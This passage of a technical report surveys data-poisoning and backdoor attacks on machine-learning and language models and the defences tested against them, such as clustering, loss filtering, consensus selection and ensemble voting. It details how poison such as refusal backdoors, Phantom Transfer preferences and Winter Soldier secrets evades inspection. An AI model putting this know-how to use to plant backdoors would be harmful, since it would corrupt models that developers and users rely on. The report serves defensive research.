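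A developer could avoid this by inspecting the pool before selection, or by scoring a new batch together with older labelled data, so that poison is a minority again. But inspecting the pool means training a model on far more data, and the rarer the poison is, the more it must differ from clean data to be detected.

### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), the developer again trains on the suspect data and groups records by label. For each label, an algorithm compresses the activations of the last hidden layer and divides them into two clusters. The assumption is that the model gives clean and poisoned records the same label based on different features. For example, it labels a stop sign with a sticker "speed limit" because of the sticker, but labels a real speed-limit sign that way because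 of the number.

The algorithm always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the developer needs a way to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues proposed three:

- **Compare sizes.** Clean classes tended to split about evenly, while more than 99% of the poison usually ended up in a cluster of its own. A small cluster is therefore suspicious.
- **Measure how distinct the clusters are.** If two clusters describe the data much better than one, the smaller is probably poison.
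- **Retrain without one cluster.** If the new model mostly gives the removed records some other label, they were probably mislabelled.

The two checks that rely on cluster size fail when selection has concentrated the poison. When half of a class is poisoned, it splits evenly, as a clean class does, and above half, the smaller cluster is the clean one. Retraining doesn't depend directly on cluster size, but it works by detecting wrong labels, so it should miss clean-label poison. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clustering also cannot separate the poison well when the trigger is as subtle as a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image.

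More recent detectors use a trained language model's activations to recognise when a prompt has triggered a backdoor. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) tested one such detector on Llama 2 7B. Its accuracy was 98% to 100% on two older backdoors, but only 5% to 13% on an attack that trained the model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen topic. In that last test, the detector was trained on refusals about one topic and tested on refusals about another.

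### Removing high-loss records

Another defence assumes that a model learns its ordinary task faster than it learns the poison. If so, the poisoned records should still have a high loss early in training, and the developer can use this to find and discard them.

Al Mamun and colleagues tried this with the same refusal attack. They fine-tuned Llama 7B for six passes on 10,000 records, 1% of them poisoned. Removing the half of the records with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poison, about what random removal would achieve. The poison's survival rate was therefore 52% at a budget of 50%, an enrichment of 1.04, which means the remaining data was very slightly more contaminated than the original set.

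Their explanation is that safety training had already taught the model how to word refusals, so refusals about a new topic were easy to learn and did not stand out.

Some defences treat low loss, rather than high loss, as suspicious, because a model can learn a simple trigger faster than it learns to recognise a dog. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested one such defence by using it to choose the 1,000 least suspicious images from poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. For six of twelve attacks, the chosen images contained more poison than a random subset would. A developer who doesn't know the payload can't tell whether to discard the high-loss or the low-loss examples.

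Removing high-loss records should work less well when the poison is concentrated. Models learn common patterns quickly, so if most of the selected records are refusals, the clean answers may be the ones with high loss.

### Tracing a bad output back to its source

If a model has done something harmful, a developer can use influence scores to look for the cause. The developer uses the bad output as the test example and ranks the training records by how much each contributed to it. This assumes that someone has noticed the bad output and that a few records account for much of it.

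Tran and colleagues point out that influence methods do not directly apply to backdoors, since the model behaves correctly on typical test examples. Until somebody finds the trigger, there is no bad output to trace. Large amounts of poison can also be hard to trace to single records. If hundreds of records train the model to give the same refusal, removing any one of them changes little, as in the earlier example of two identical records. Adding up the scores for each supplier might work better than ranking single records.

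Zeng and colleagues tested a related score, *self-influence*, that needs no bad output. It measures how much a record affects the model's loss on that same record. Selecting records by this score produced a completely clean subset for one of the twelve attacks, but did worse than random selection for seven. Calculating the score took about five and a half hours, while training the model took an hour and a half.

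### Finding clean data to compare against

Many detectors need a small set of records known to be clean. Zeng and colleagues showed that slight contamination of this set can make a defence much less effective. One detector caught 99.95% of poisoned images when it had 100 clean images to learn from, but only 3.11% when one of those 100 was poisoned. A method for removing backdoors cut the attack success rate to about 13% with a clean set, but the rate was 82% when 8 of the set's 1,000 images were poisoned.

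Having people check the reference set is only a partial solution. In one experiment, 48 inspectors from three labelling companies each checked 1,000 small images, 10% of them poisoned. They missed about 8% of the poisoned images when only the labels were wrong and 11% when the attacker had changed both label and image. When only the image had changed, they missed more than 86%, compared with the 90% they would have missed by flagging one image in ten at random.

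Meta-Sift, the team's own method, looks for a way to divide the data so that a model trained on one part does badly on the other. In simplified form, it chooses a subset B to

maximise the loss, on all records outside B, of a model trained on B,

where B must contain most of the data. The idea is that poison follows different patterns from clean data, so a model that has seen only clean records should find it hard to predict. Trying every possible division would be impossible, so the method gives each record a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights during training. It repeats this several times with randomly altered images and keeps the records with the highest average weight.

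For all twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift found an unpoisoned subset of 1,000 images in less than ten minutes. Larger subsets were less reliable when the attacker had changed only the images. In a traffic-sign collection of about 39,000 images, precision held for subsets of up to roughly 2,000.

Like the other methods, Meta-Sift is weak when poison is common. If poison outnumbers clean data, the larger and more consistent part may be the poisoned one. In the tests, poison never exceeded a third of any class. The tests also used only images with fixed labels, so they don't show that Meta-Sift can find clean examples among a chatbot's instructions and answers.

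### Preferences hidden in harmless text

All these methods rely on the assumption that poisoned records differ detectably from clean ones, and *subliminal learning* casts doubt on it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, then ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They train a second model, the student, only on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says cats.

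This worked with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and some small open models. The effect nearly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different model families, which seriously limits its use as a poisoning method. Also, few developers would train on long lists of random numbers.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, adapted the idea to ordinary instruction data. They told a teacher model, usually Google's Gemma 3 12B, to love a target such as the United Kingdom and to answer briefly, then had it answer the questions in the Alpaca dataset. They deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, along with any answer in which GPT-5.1-mini detected the slightest favourable sentiment in three readings. The remaining records looked like a dataset for teaching concise answers, such as one that converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit.

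Students from other model families still picked up the preference. Across three additional students and two targets, the students named the target as their favourite on between 6% and 96% of questions.

The team then tested eleven treatments of the data, including random removal as a control. The table shows the share of 50 questions on which GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on the treated data, while models trained on clean data hardly ever named it.

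| Treatment | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 10% at random | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word-frequency filter tuned to the poison | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Language-model judge told how the attack works | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrase every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
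| Classifier trained on examples of the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

The other four treatments, including two more outlier detectors, left rates between 32% and 84%. Paraphrasing and the trained classifier helped most overall, but neither reduced the rate for the United Kingdom. The word-frequency filters and judges caught at most 5.8% of the poisoned records and flagged clean records at roughly the same rate.

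The basic versions of the filters did catch every record in an older backdoor dataset that used a conspicuous trigger word. A judge given information about the attack also caught every record in two attacks that hid information in the wording of harmless answers.

The results for spectral signatures and activation clustering are weaker evidence than they seem, because the main datasets were entirely poisoned. These methods had no clean majority to compare with, and any records they left in were still poisoned. The judge's failure is more informative because the judge read the records for signs of the target and did not need a clean majority. A backdoored version, in which half the records were clean, also survived the judge and paraphrasing.

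The share of poison matters more here than in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean records worked about as well as training on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, and both mixtures are 40% poison. One commenter discussing the team's post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* suggested that the results differ because ordinary data counteracts a broad preference but doesn't weaken a backdoor, since it never contains the rare trigger.

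An attacker who supplies only a small part of a pool would therefore need the selector to pick these records at a higher rate than the rest. Nobody has tested whether a selector would do this. A selector that rewards detail, as DEITA does, might well reject such short answers.

The team does not know what carries the preference. Open-ended questions transmit it better than factual ones, which suggests that subtle habits of wording are responsible. But text that expressed the preference openly transmitted it less well. The team made that text by adjusting the teacher's internal activations instead of its instructions. The researchers write in their post that they cannot identify the poison in the data even when they know the target.

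Asking the finished model about its preferences worked better than reading the data. In tests of one model under the standard attack, a judge found something odd every time, compared with 30% of the time for a clean model. Questioning worked much less well against the backdoored version.

### Teaching a response that never appears in the data

A developer who sees a model produce a harmful phrase might search the training data for it. Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues showed in *Winter Soldier* (ICLR 2026) that this search can find nothing. They trained language models to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training text.

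For each secret, they looked for a passage x that maximises

cos(gradient of the loss on the secret response, gradient of the loss on x).

As with Bi-QSTO, the attack on fine-tuning data described earlier, training on x moves the model in nearly the same direction as training on the target.

Poison made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. The team used it defensively, to let the owner of a dataset prove that someone had trained on it. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a randomly chosen token has a 0.04% chance of being among a model's 20 most likely predictions. The largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, predicted so many of the secret tokens that the probability of doing so by chance was below 10⁻⁵⁵. The model did about as well as a clean one on standard tests.

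However, the poisoned passages were mostly disjointed words. In a 2025 preprint of *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues), an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated all of them as low quality. An ordinary selector would stop this version of the attack, even though searching for the secret would not. A more fluent version may be possible, since Bi-QSTO combined a similar objective with a quality score. The secrets in these experiments were also only a few random tokens long, much simpler than a harmful skill or belief.

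### What inspection can catch

Inspection works best when the developer can specify a property that clean records rarely have, such as a wrong label, a conspicuous trigger or gibberish. Some payloads that got past quality selectors also have such a property. In the insecure-code experiments, Ren and colleagues found that an automated security checker and a language-model judge agreed on at least 99% of the trained models' outputs. A developer could run similar checks on code before training, although they did not test this. Detecting false facts is harder because it requires knowing the truth.

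Outlier detectors fail when poisoned records make up a large share of the selected data, but that large share makes the poison easier to find by reading a random sample. If 55% of the selected records contain refusals of harmless requests, a random sample of 20 will include 11 of them on average, and the chance that it includes none is about one in nine million. Even if only 5% of the records are poisoned, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes none of them is less than 1%.

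Inspection works only if the reader can recognise the poison, which is not possible for some attacks. Most inspectors missed faint changes to correctly labelled images, and even a judge that had been given the target missed Phantom Transfer. For attacks like these, a developer has to rely more on how the records were selected and on tests of the finished model.

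## Selection rules that are harder to manipulate

Most of the attacks described so far work because a high enough score from one selector guarantees a record a place in the training set. A developer can weaken that guarantee by adding randomness to the selection or using a second selector, and can also limit how much any one record or supplier affects the model. Each of these defences discards some good data, reduces accuracy or adds computing time.

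### Choosing some records by other criteria

The Penn State attack on active learning works because uncertainty sampling always picks the attacker's record. As a defence, Miller and colleagues tested a *mixed strategy*. For each query, with probability p, the program picks the record whose label has the highest expected benefit to the classifier. Otherwise it uses uncertainty sampling. The attacker chooses records with the lowest expected benefit, so the first rule is unlikely to pick them. At p = 0.75, the attacker can count on only about a quarter of the queries.

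Under attack, accuracy improved as p rose from 0.25 to 0.75, on both the two clouds of points and the handwritten digits. Without an attack, these mixtures all performed about equally well, although pure uncertainty sampling still did best on the digits. At p = 1, which drops uncertainty sampling altogether, the learner chose too many records from one class and settled on a less accurate boundary, with or without an attack. Uncertainty sampling is also good at finding classes the developer doesn't yet know about.

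The study reports error curves averaged over ten trials. Its classifiers were small and linear, and its attacker targeted only uncertainty sampling. An attacker who expected a mixture of two selection rules might submit records that score fairly well under both.

*Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks* (Lin, Luley and Xiong, 2021) combines a different selection rule with a check on the labels. The method groups similar records and picks those least like anything already labelled. After each round, the developer tests the new model on a protected set that the attacker cannot see. If accuracy falls too far, three more annotators relabel the new records, and the developer discards any they disagree on.

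The test used pictures of aeroplanes and frogs, with one of eleven annotators deliberately labelling aeroplanes as frogs. The method reached 89% accuracy using about a third of the labels, while random selection without the checks stayed near 50%. The comparison doesn't show how much the selection rule contributed, since the checks could account for most of the gain. A backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged would not trigger the checks.

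### How much a random share helps

The formula E = S_p/b shows what randomness can achieve for a selector with a fixed budget. Suppose a pool holds 10,000 records, the developer keeps 1,500, and every poisoned record outscores every clean one. The table gives the expected results when the pool contains 1,000 poisoned records and when it contains 100.

| How the developer fills 1,500 places | Poison kept, of 1,000 | E | Poison kept, of 100 | E |
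|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 1,000 | 6.67 | 100 | 6.67 |
| 750 by score, then 750 at random | 770 | 5.14 | 100 | 6.67 |
| At random from the 3,000 highest scores | 500 | 3.33 | 50 | 3.33 |
| At random from the whole pool | 150 | 1 | 15 | 1 |

Reserving half the places for random draws reduces enrichment a little, but only when there are too many poisoned records to fit in the places filled by score. Here, all 100 poisoned records fit into those 750 places, so S_p is still 1 and E is still 1/0.15.

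Drawing at random from a longer shortlist works better. If the shortlist is the top share c of the pool, each record on it has a probability b/c of being chosen. The average S_p therefore cannot exceed b/c, and the average E cannot exceed 1/c, even if the attacker knows the selector perfectly. With c = 30%, the limit on average E is 3.33.

The drawback is that the best clean records also have only a 50% chance of being selected. A supplier can make up for the lower selection rate by submitting twice as many poisoned records, unless the developer limits submissions.

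### Requiring two selectors to agree

CONCERT, the defence with the supplier audit described earlier, also has a rule for choosing records. Ren and colleagues start with the developer's existing selector, which they call the anchor. From a list of other selectors, they pair it with the one whose ranking of the pool is least correlated with the anchor's. They then score each record by the worse of its two ranks and keep the records with the best scores.

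Suppose a developer wants two of the five records below, and record A is poison written to please the anchor.

| Record | Anchor's rank | Partner's rank | Average rank | Worse rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (poisoned) | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The anchor alone would choose A and B. Averaging the ranks would too, because A's first place makes up for its fourth. The worse-rank rule judges A only by its fourth place, so the developer gets B and C. The rule also rejects E, which the partner ranked first, so it can lose good records that only one selector ranks highly. In the insecure-code experiment, averaging let in 7 of the 93 poisoned records and the worse-rank rule let in none.

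The rule guarantees that every selected record ranks at or above a common cutoff with both selectors, but the selected set can still contain poison, and the cutoff can be quite low. If the two rankings are unrelated, the share of records in the top fraction t of both is t². Filling a 15% budget then requires t = √0.15, or 39%. A poisoned record would have to rank in the top 39% with both selectors, but would not have to be in the top 15% with either.

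DEITA was the anchor in both main tests. In the table, "clean data kept" means the share of DEITA's high-value clean records that the developer keeps.

| | False facts | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | AlpaGasus | IFD |
| E with DEITA alone | 3.59 | 6.67 |
| E with CONCERT | 0.67 | 0 |
| E with the partner alone | 0.17 | 0 |
| Clean data kept with CONCERT | 96.2% | 89.5% |
| Clean data kept with the partner alone | 51.4% | 60.1% |

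With CONCERT, the fine-tuned models produced no insecure code on the 90 test prompts in three training runs. The harm from false facts fell by 75%, but this figure comes from a single run. An enrichment of 0.67 means about 50 of the 500 false facts still got in.

In both tests, the partner alone rejected nearly all the poison. CONCERT's advantage over switching to the partner was that it kept much more of the good data. The tests therefore provide little evidence about payloads that both selectors tend to select. IFD, for example, has an enrichment of 3.63 for false facts, so it would have been a poor partner for DEITA in that test. Ren and colleagues report that arbitrary pairs do not provide safety. Their rule for choosing a partner selected AlpaGasus from three candidates in the false-facts test, but IFD was the only candidate in the code test.

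The second selector also adds computing time. For a pool of 5,500 records, DEITA took 0.069 hours on one H100, a high-end data-centre processor, and AlpaGasus took 0.97 hours. Ren and colleagues consider the total small compared with the fine-tuning run it protects. At the same rate, scoring a million records with both would take about 190 processor-hours, and trying several possible partners would take longer.

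An attacker can work out which partner the developer will use, because the rule is public and depends only on scores. Ren and colleagues therefore tested an attacker who prepares up to 32 versions of each record, checks how both selectors rank each version, and submits the one whose worse rank is best. None of the insecure code was selected. With a weaker set of false facts, enrichment rose from 0.44 to 0.56, compared with 1.64 for the anchor alone. Choosing among versions helps only if at least one version does well with both selectors, which apparently rarely happened.

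The attacker in the test only reranked versions from a fixed generator and did not generate new records with both selectors in mind. Li and colleagues satisfied a quality selector by repeatedly rewriting records, which suggests that this omission is serious, although they did not test their attack on CONCERT.

### Training separate models and letting them vote

Consensus reduces the amount of poison but provides no guarantee about the finished model's answers. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides such a guarantee by training many models instead of one. A hash function assigns each record to one of k partitions, using only the record's content. The developer trains one model on each partition, and the models vote on every answer. A poisoned record lands in only one partition, so it can corrupt at most one vote.

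Suppose 50 models classify a photograph, and 30 vote for dog, 12 for cat and 8 for fox. Each added poisoned record can turn at most one dog vote into a cat vote, which narrows the 18-vote gap by two. Nine such records could produce a tie at 21 votes each, so the answer "dog" is certain to withstand nine added records if dog wins ties, and eight if cat does. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, because it removes one version and adds another.

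The proof holds whatever the poison looks like, but each model is trained on only a small part of the data. The last column below gives the number of changes that the vote provably withstands for at least half of the test images.

| Type of attack | Data | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding or removing records | MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Adding or removing records | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
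| Adding or removing records | CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Changing labels only | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| Changing labels only | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 reduced both accuracy and protection, because weaker models disagree more and leave a smaller gap between the top two answers. The results are much better when the adversary can change only labels. Every model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and only the labels need to be divided among the models. This version suits a developer who trusts the records but not the annotators.

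The classifiers are old, but the proof doesn't depend on their design. It assumes that one bad record can corrupt a whole model, which is often too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses information about the models' internals to calculate the worst case for label attacks.

Training many models need not take longer than training one. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, made each model narrower as the number of models grew. Training sixteen of them took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model. But classifying 50,000 images took 119 seconds instead of 15, because every model has to process every image.

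### What selection does to the guarantee

The proof covers changes to the training set, but a supplier changes the pool from which that set is selected. Suppose the selector gives each record a fixed score and keeps the top 1,500. A poisoned record that gets in pushes out a clean one, usually from a different partition, so it can affect two votes instead of one. In the dog example, the vote is then guaranteed to withstand only four poisoned records instead of nine.

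Many selectors weaken the guarantee more because a record's score or selection depends on other records. DEITA skips records that are too similar to those it has already chosen, and CONCERT chooses its partner by comparing scores across the whole pool. One poisoned record could then change the selection in many partitions, and the proof would no longer limit that record's effect.

Levine and Feizi dealt with a small version of this problem in their experiments. They had borrowed code that rescaled images using statistics from the entire training set, which would have let one image influence every model. They calculated the statistics separately for each partition instead.

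A developer could apply the same method to selection by dividing the pool first and running an independent selector inside each partition. One poisoned record would again affect only one vote. This follows from the proof, not from an experiment, and each selector would have fewer records to choose from. The guarantee would also cover few poisoned records compared with the attacks described earlier, in which selectors sometimes kept hundreds.

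### Voting on generated text

Voting is harder to apply to a language model because each word depends on the words before it, so one corrupted word can change the rest of the answer. The same answer can also be worded in many harmless ways. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore distinguishes between *stability*, meaning that poison cannot change the output, and *validity*, meaning that poison cannot produce a particular harmful output.

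The second is often easier to guarantee. In the dog example, 10 poisoned records could make "cat" win outright. An attacker who wanted "wolf", which has no votes, would need 16, enough to give wolf 16 votes and leave dog with 14.

Ghitu and Wicker certified an agent's choice of tools against an adversary who changes up to 0.5% of the fine-tuning data. In tests with actual backdoors, the voting method reduced attack success from 40–48% to below 6%. The main drawback is again that answers take longer, since many models have to run. Fine-tuning only part of each model makes this faster but weakens the guarantee.

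### Active learners that know when to abstain

A vote can be stable and still wrong, since the models might have made the same mistake without any poison. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, aim to guarantee that an answer is correct. Their learner considers a fixed set of possible classification rules and abstains when it isn't confident. Its confident answers are certain to be correct if the true rule is in that set and the adversary has corrupted no more than a share η of the data.

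In the active-learning version, suppose the pool holds 10,000 records and η is 1%, so up to 100 records may be corrupt. The learner works through the pool in order:

1. It asks for a record's label only if the rules still under consideration disagree about it.
2. It discards a rule once that rule contradicts more than 100 of the labels received.
3. At the end, it answers confidently only where all the remaining rules agree.

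The true rule can contradict only corrupt labels, so the learner never discards it. When all the remaining rules agree, their answer must therefore be the true rule's answer.

This procedure is deterministic, so an adversary who knows it can predict which records the learner will ask to have labelled. The adversary can then corrupt just the first 100 of those records, and the learner may not see an uncorrupted label until its 101st query. Someone who picked records to label at random would find only about one corrupt record in every hundred.

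This is why the learner saves many labels only when corruption is rare. With m records in the pool, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs about

θ(ηm + d)

labels. Here d measures how flexible the set of rules is, and θ measures how widely rules close to the true one can still disagree. If θ is 2 and d is 10, this comes to about 220 labels at 1% corruption and 2,020 at 10%.

Balcan and colleagues also consider an adversary who cannot predict the learner's random choices. The learner can then draw records at random, and the number of labels it needs no longer grows with the size of the pool. But the guarantee holds only with high probability and covers a smaller region of confident answers. The assumption about the adversary would fail if a supplier could watch the queries and then submit new records.

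Checking whether all the remaining rules agree is feasible for some simple classifiers, such as those that separate two classes with a straight line. Checking every possible setting of a large neural network's parameters is impractical, so for now the result mainly shows how much an adaptive adversary can harm an active learner.

### Restricting what sources can contribute

Developers can also limit an adversary's opportunities before any selector runs. Checking images against the hashes described earlier catches replaced files, but it also discards many harmless images and cannot show that the originals were clean. Where storage costs and copyright allow, maintainers can avoid that loss by distributing a fixed snapshot of the files, but the snapshot preserves any poison that was present when they made it.

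Graf and colleagues suggest separating readers' comments from the main text of web pages during extraction. The developer could then delete the comments or filter them separately, so that a planted comment would no longer pass the quality filter just because the article above it is good. But deleting all comments would remove much useful writing, especially from forums, where readers' replies are often the main content.

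They also suggest giving less weight to pages that accept comments without an account. By their count, these are about 0.8% of crawled pages, so little data would be lost. A third suggestion is to compare snapshots of the same page and treat newly added comments as riskier, although most new comments on a busy page are presumably honest. Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how quickly people can post and moderating comments.

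Limiting how many records each supplier can contribute caps the number of poisoned records that are selected. Suppose a developer selects 1,500 records from a pool of 10,000, taking at most 20 from each supplier, and an attacker has 500 poisoned records in the pool. With one account, the attacker can get at most 20 of them selected, but ten accounts raise the limit to 200, so the rule works only if accounts are hard to open.

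A limit on each supplier's selection rate is less sensitive to the number of accounts. If the developer keeps at most 30% of any supplier's records, and the attacker's accounts hold only poison, S_p cannot exceed 30% and, at a 15% budget, E cannot exceed 2. As with the supplier audit, the attacker can get around the limit by adding ordinary records. If an account holds 100 poisoned records and 400 ordinary ones, the developer could keep 150 of them, including all 100 poisoned records.

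Both limits also exclude good data. A fixed number of places leaves out most of a large publisher's best work, while a maximum rate can shut out small suppliers. Under a 30% limit, for example, a local newspaper that offers three articles would get none accepted, because 30% of three is less than one. If the developer exempts small suppliers, an attacker can avoid the limit by opening hundreds of accounts that each offer three records.

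The conflict is worst for languages with little text online. A few websites may supply most of what exists, so a per-site limit would discard much of it. Developers could relax the limits to collect enough data, but as noted earlier, these are also the languages in which an attacker needs the fewest pages.
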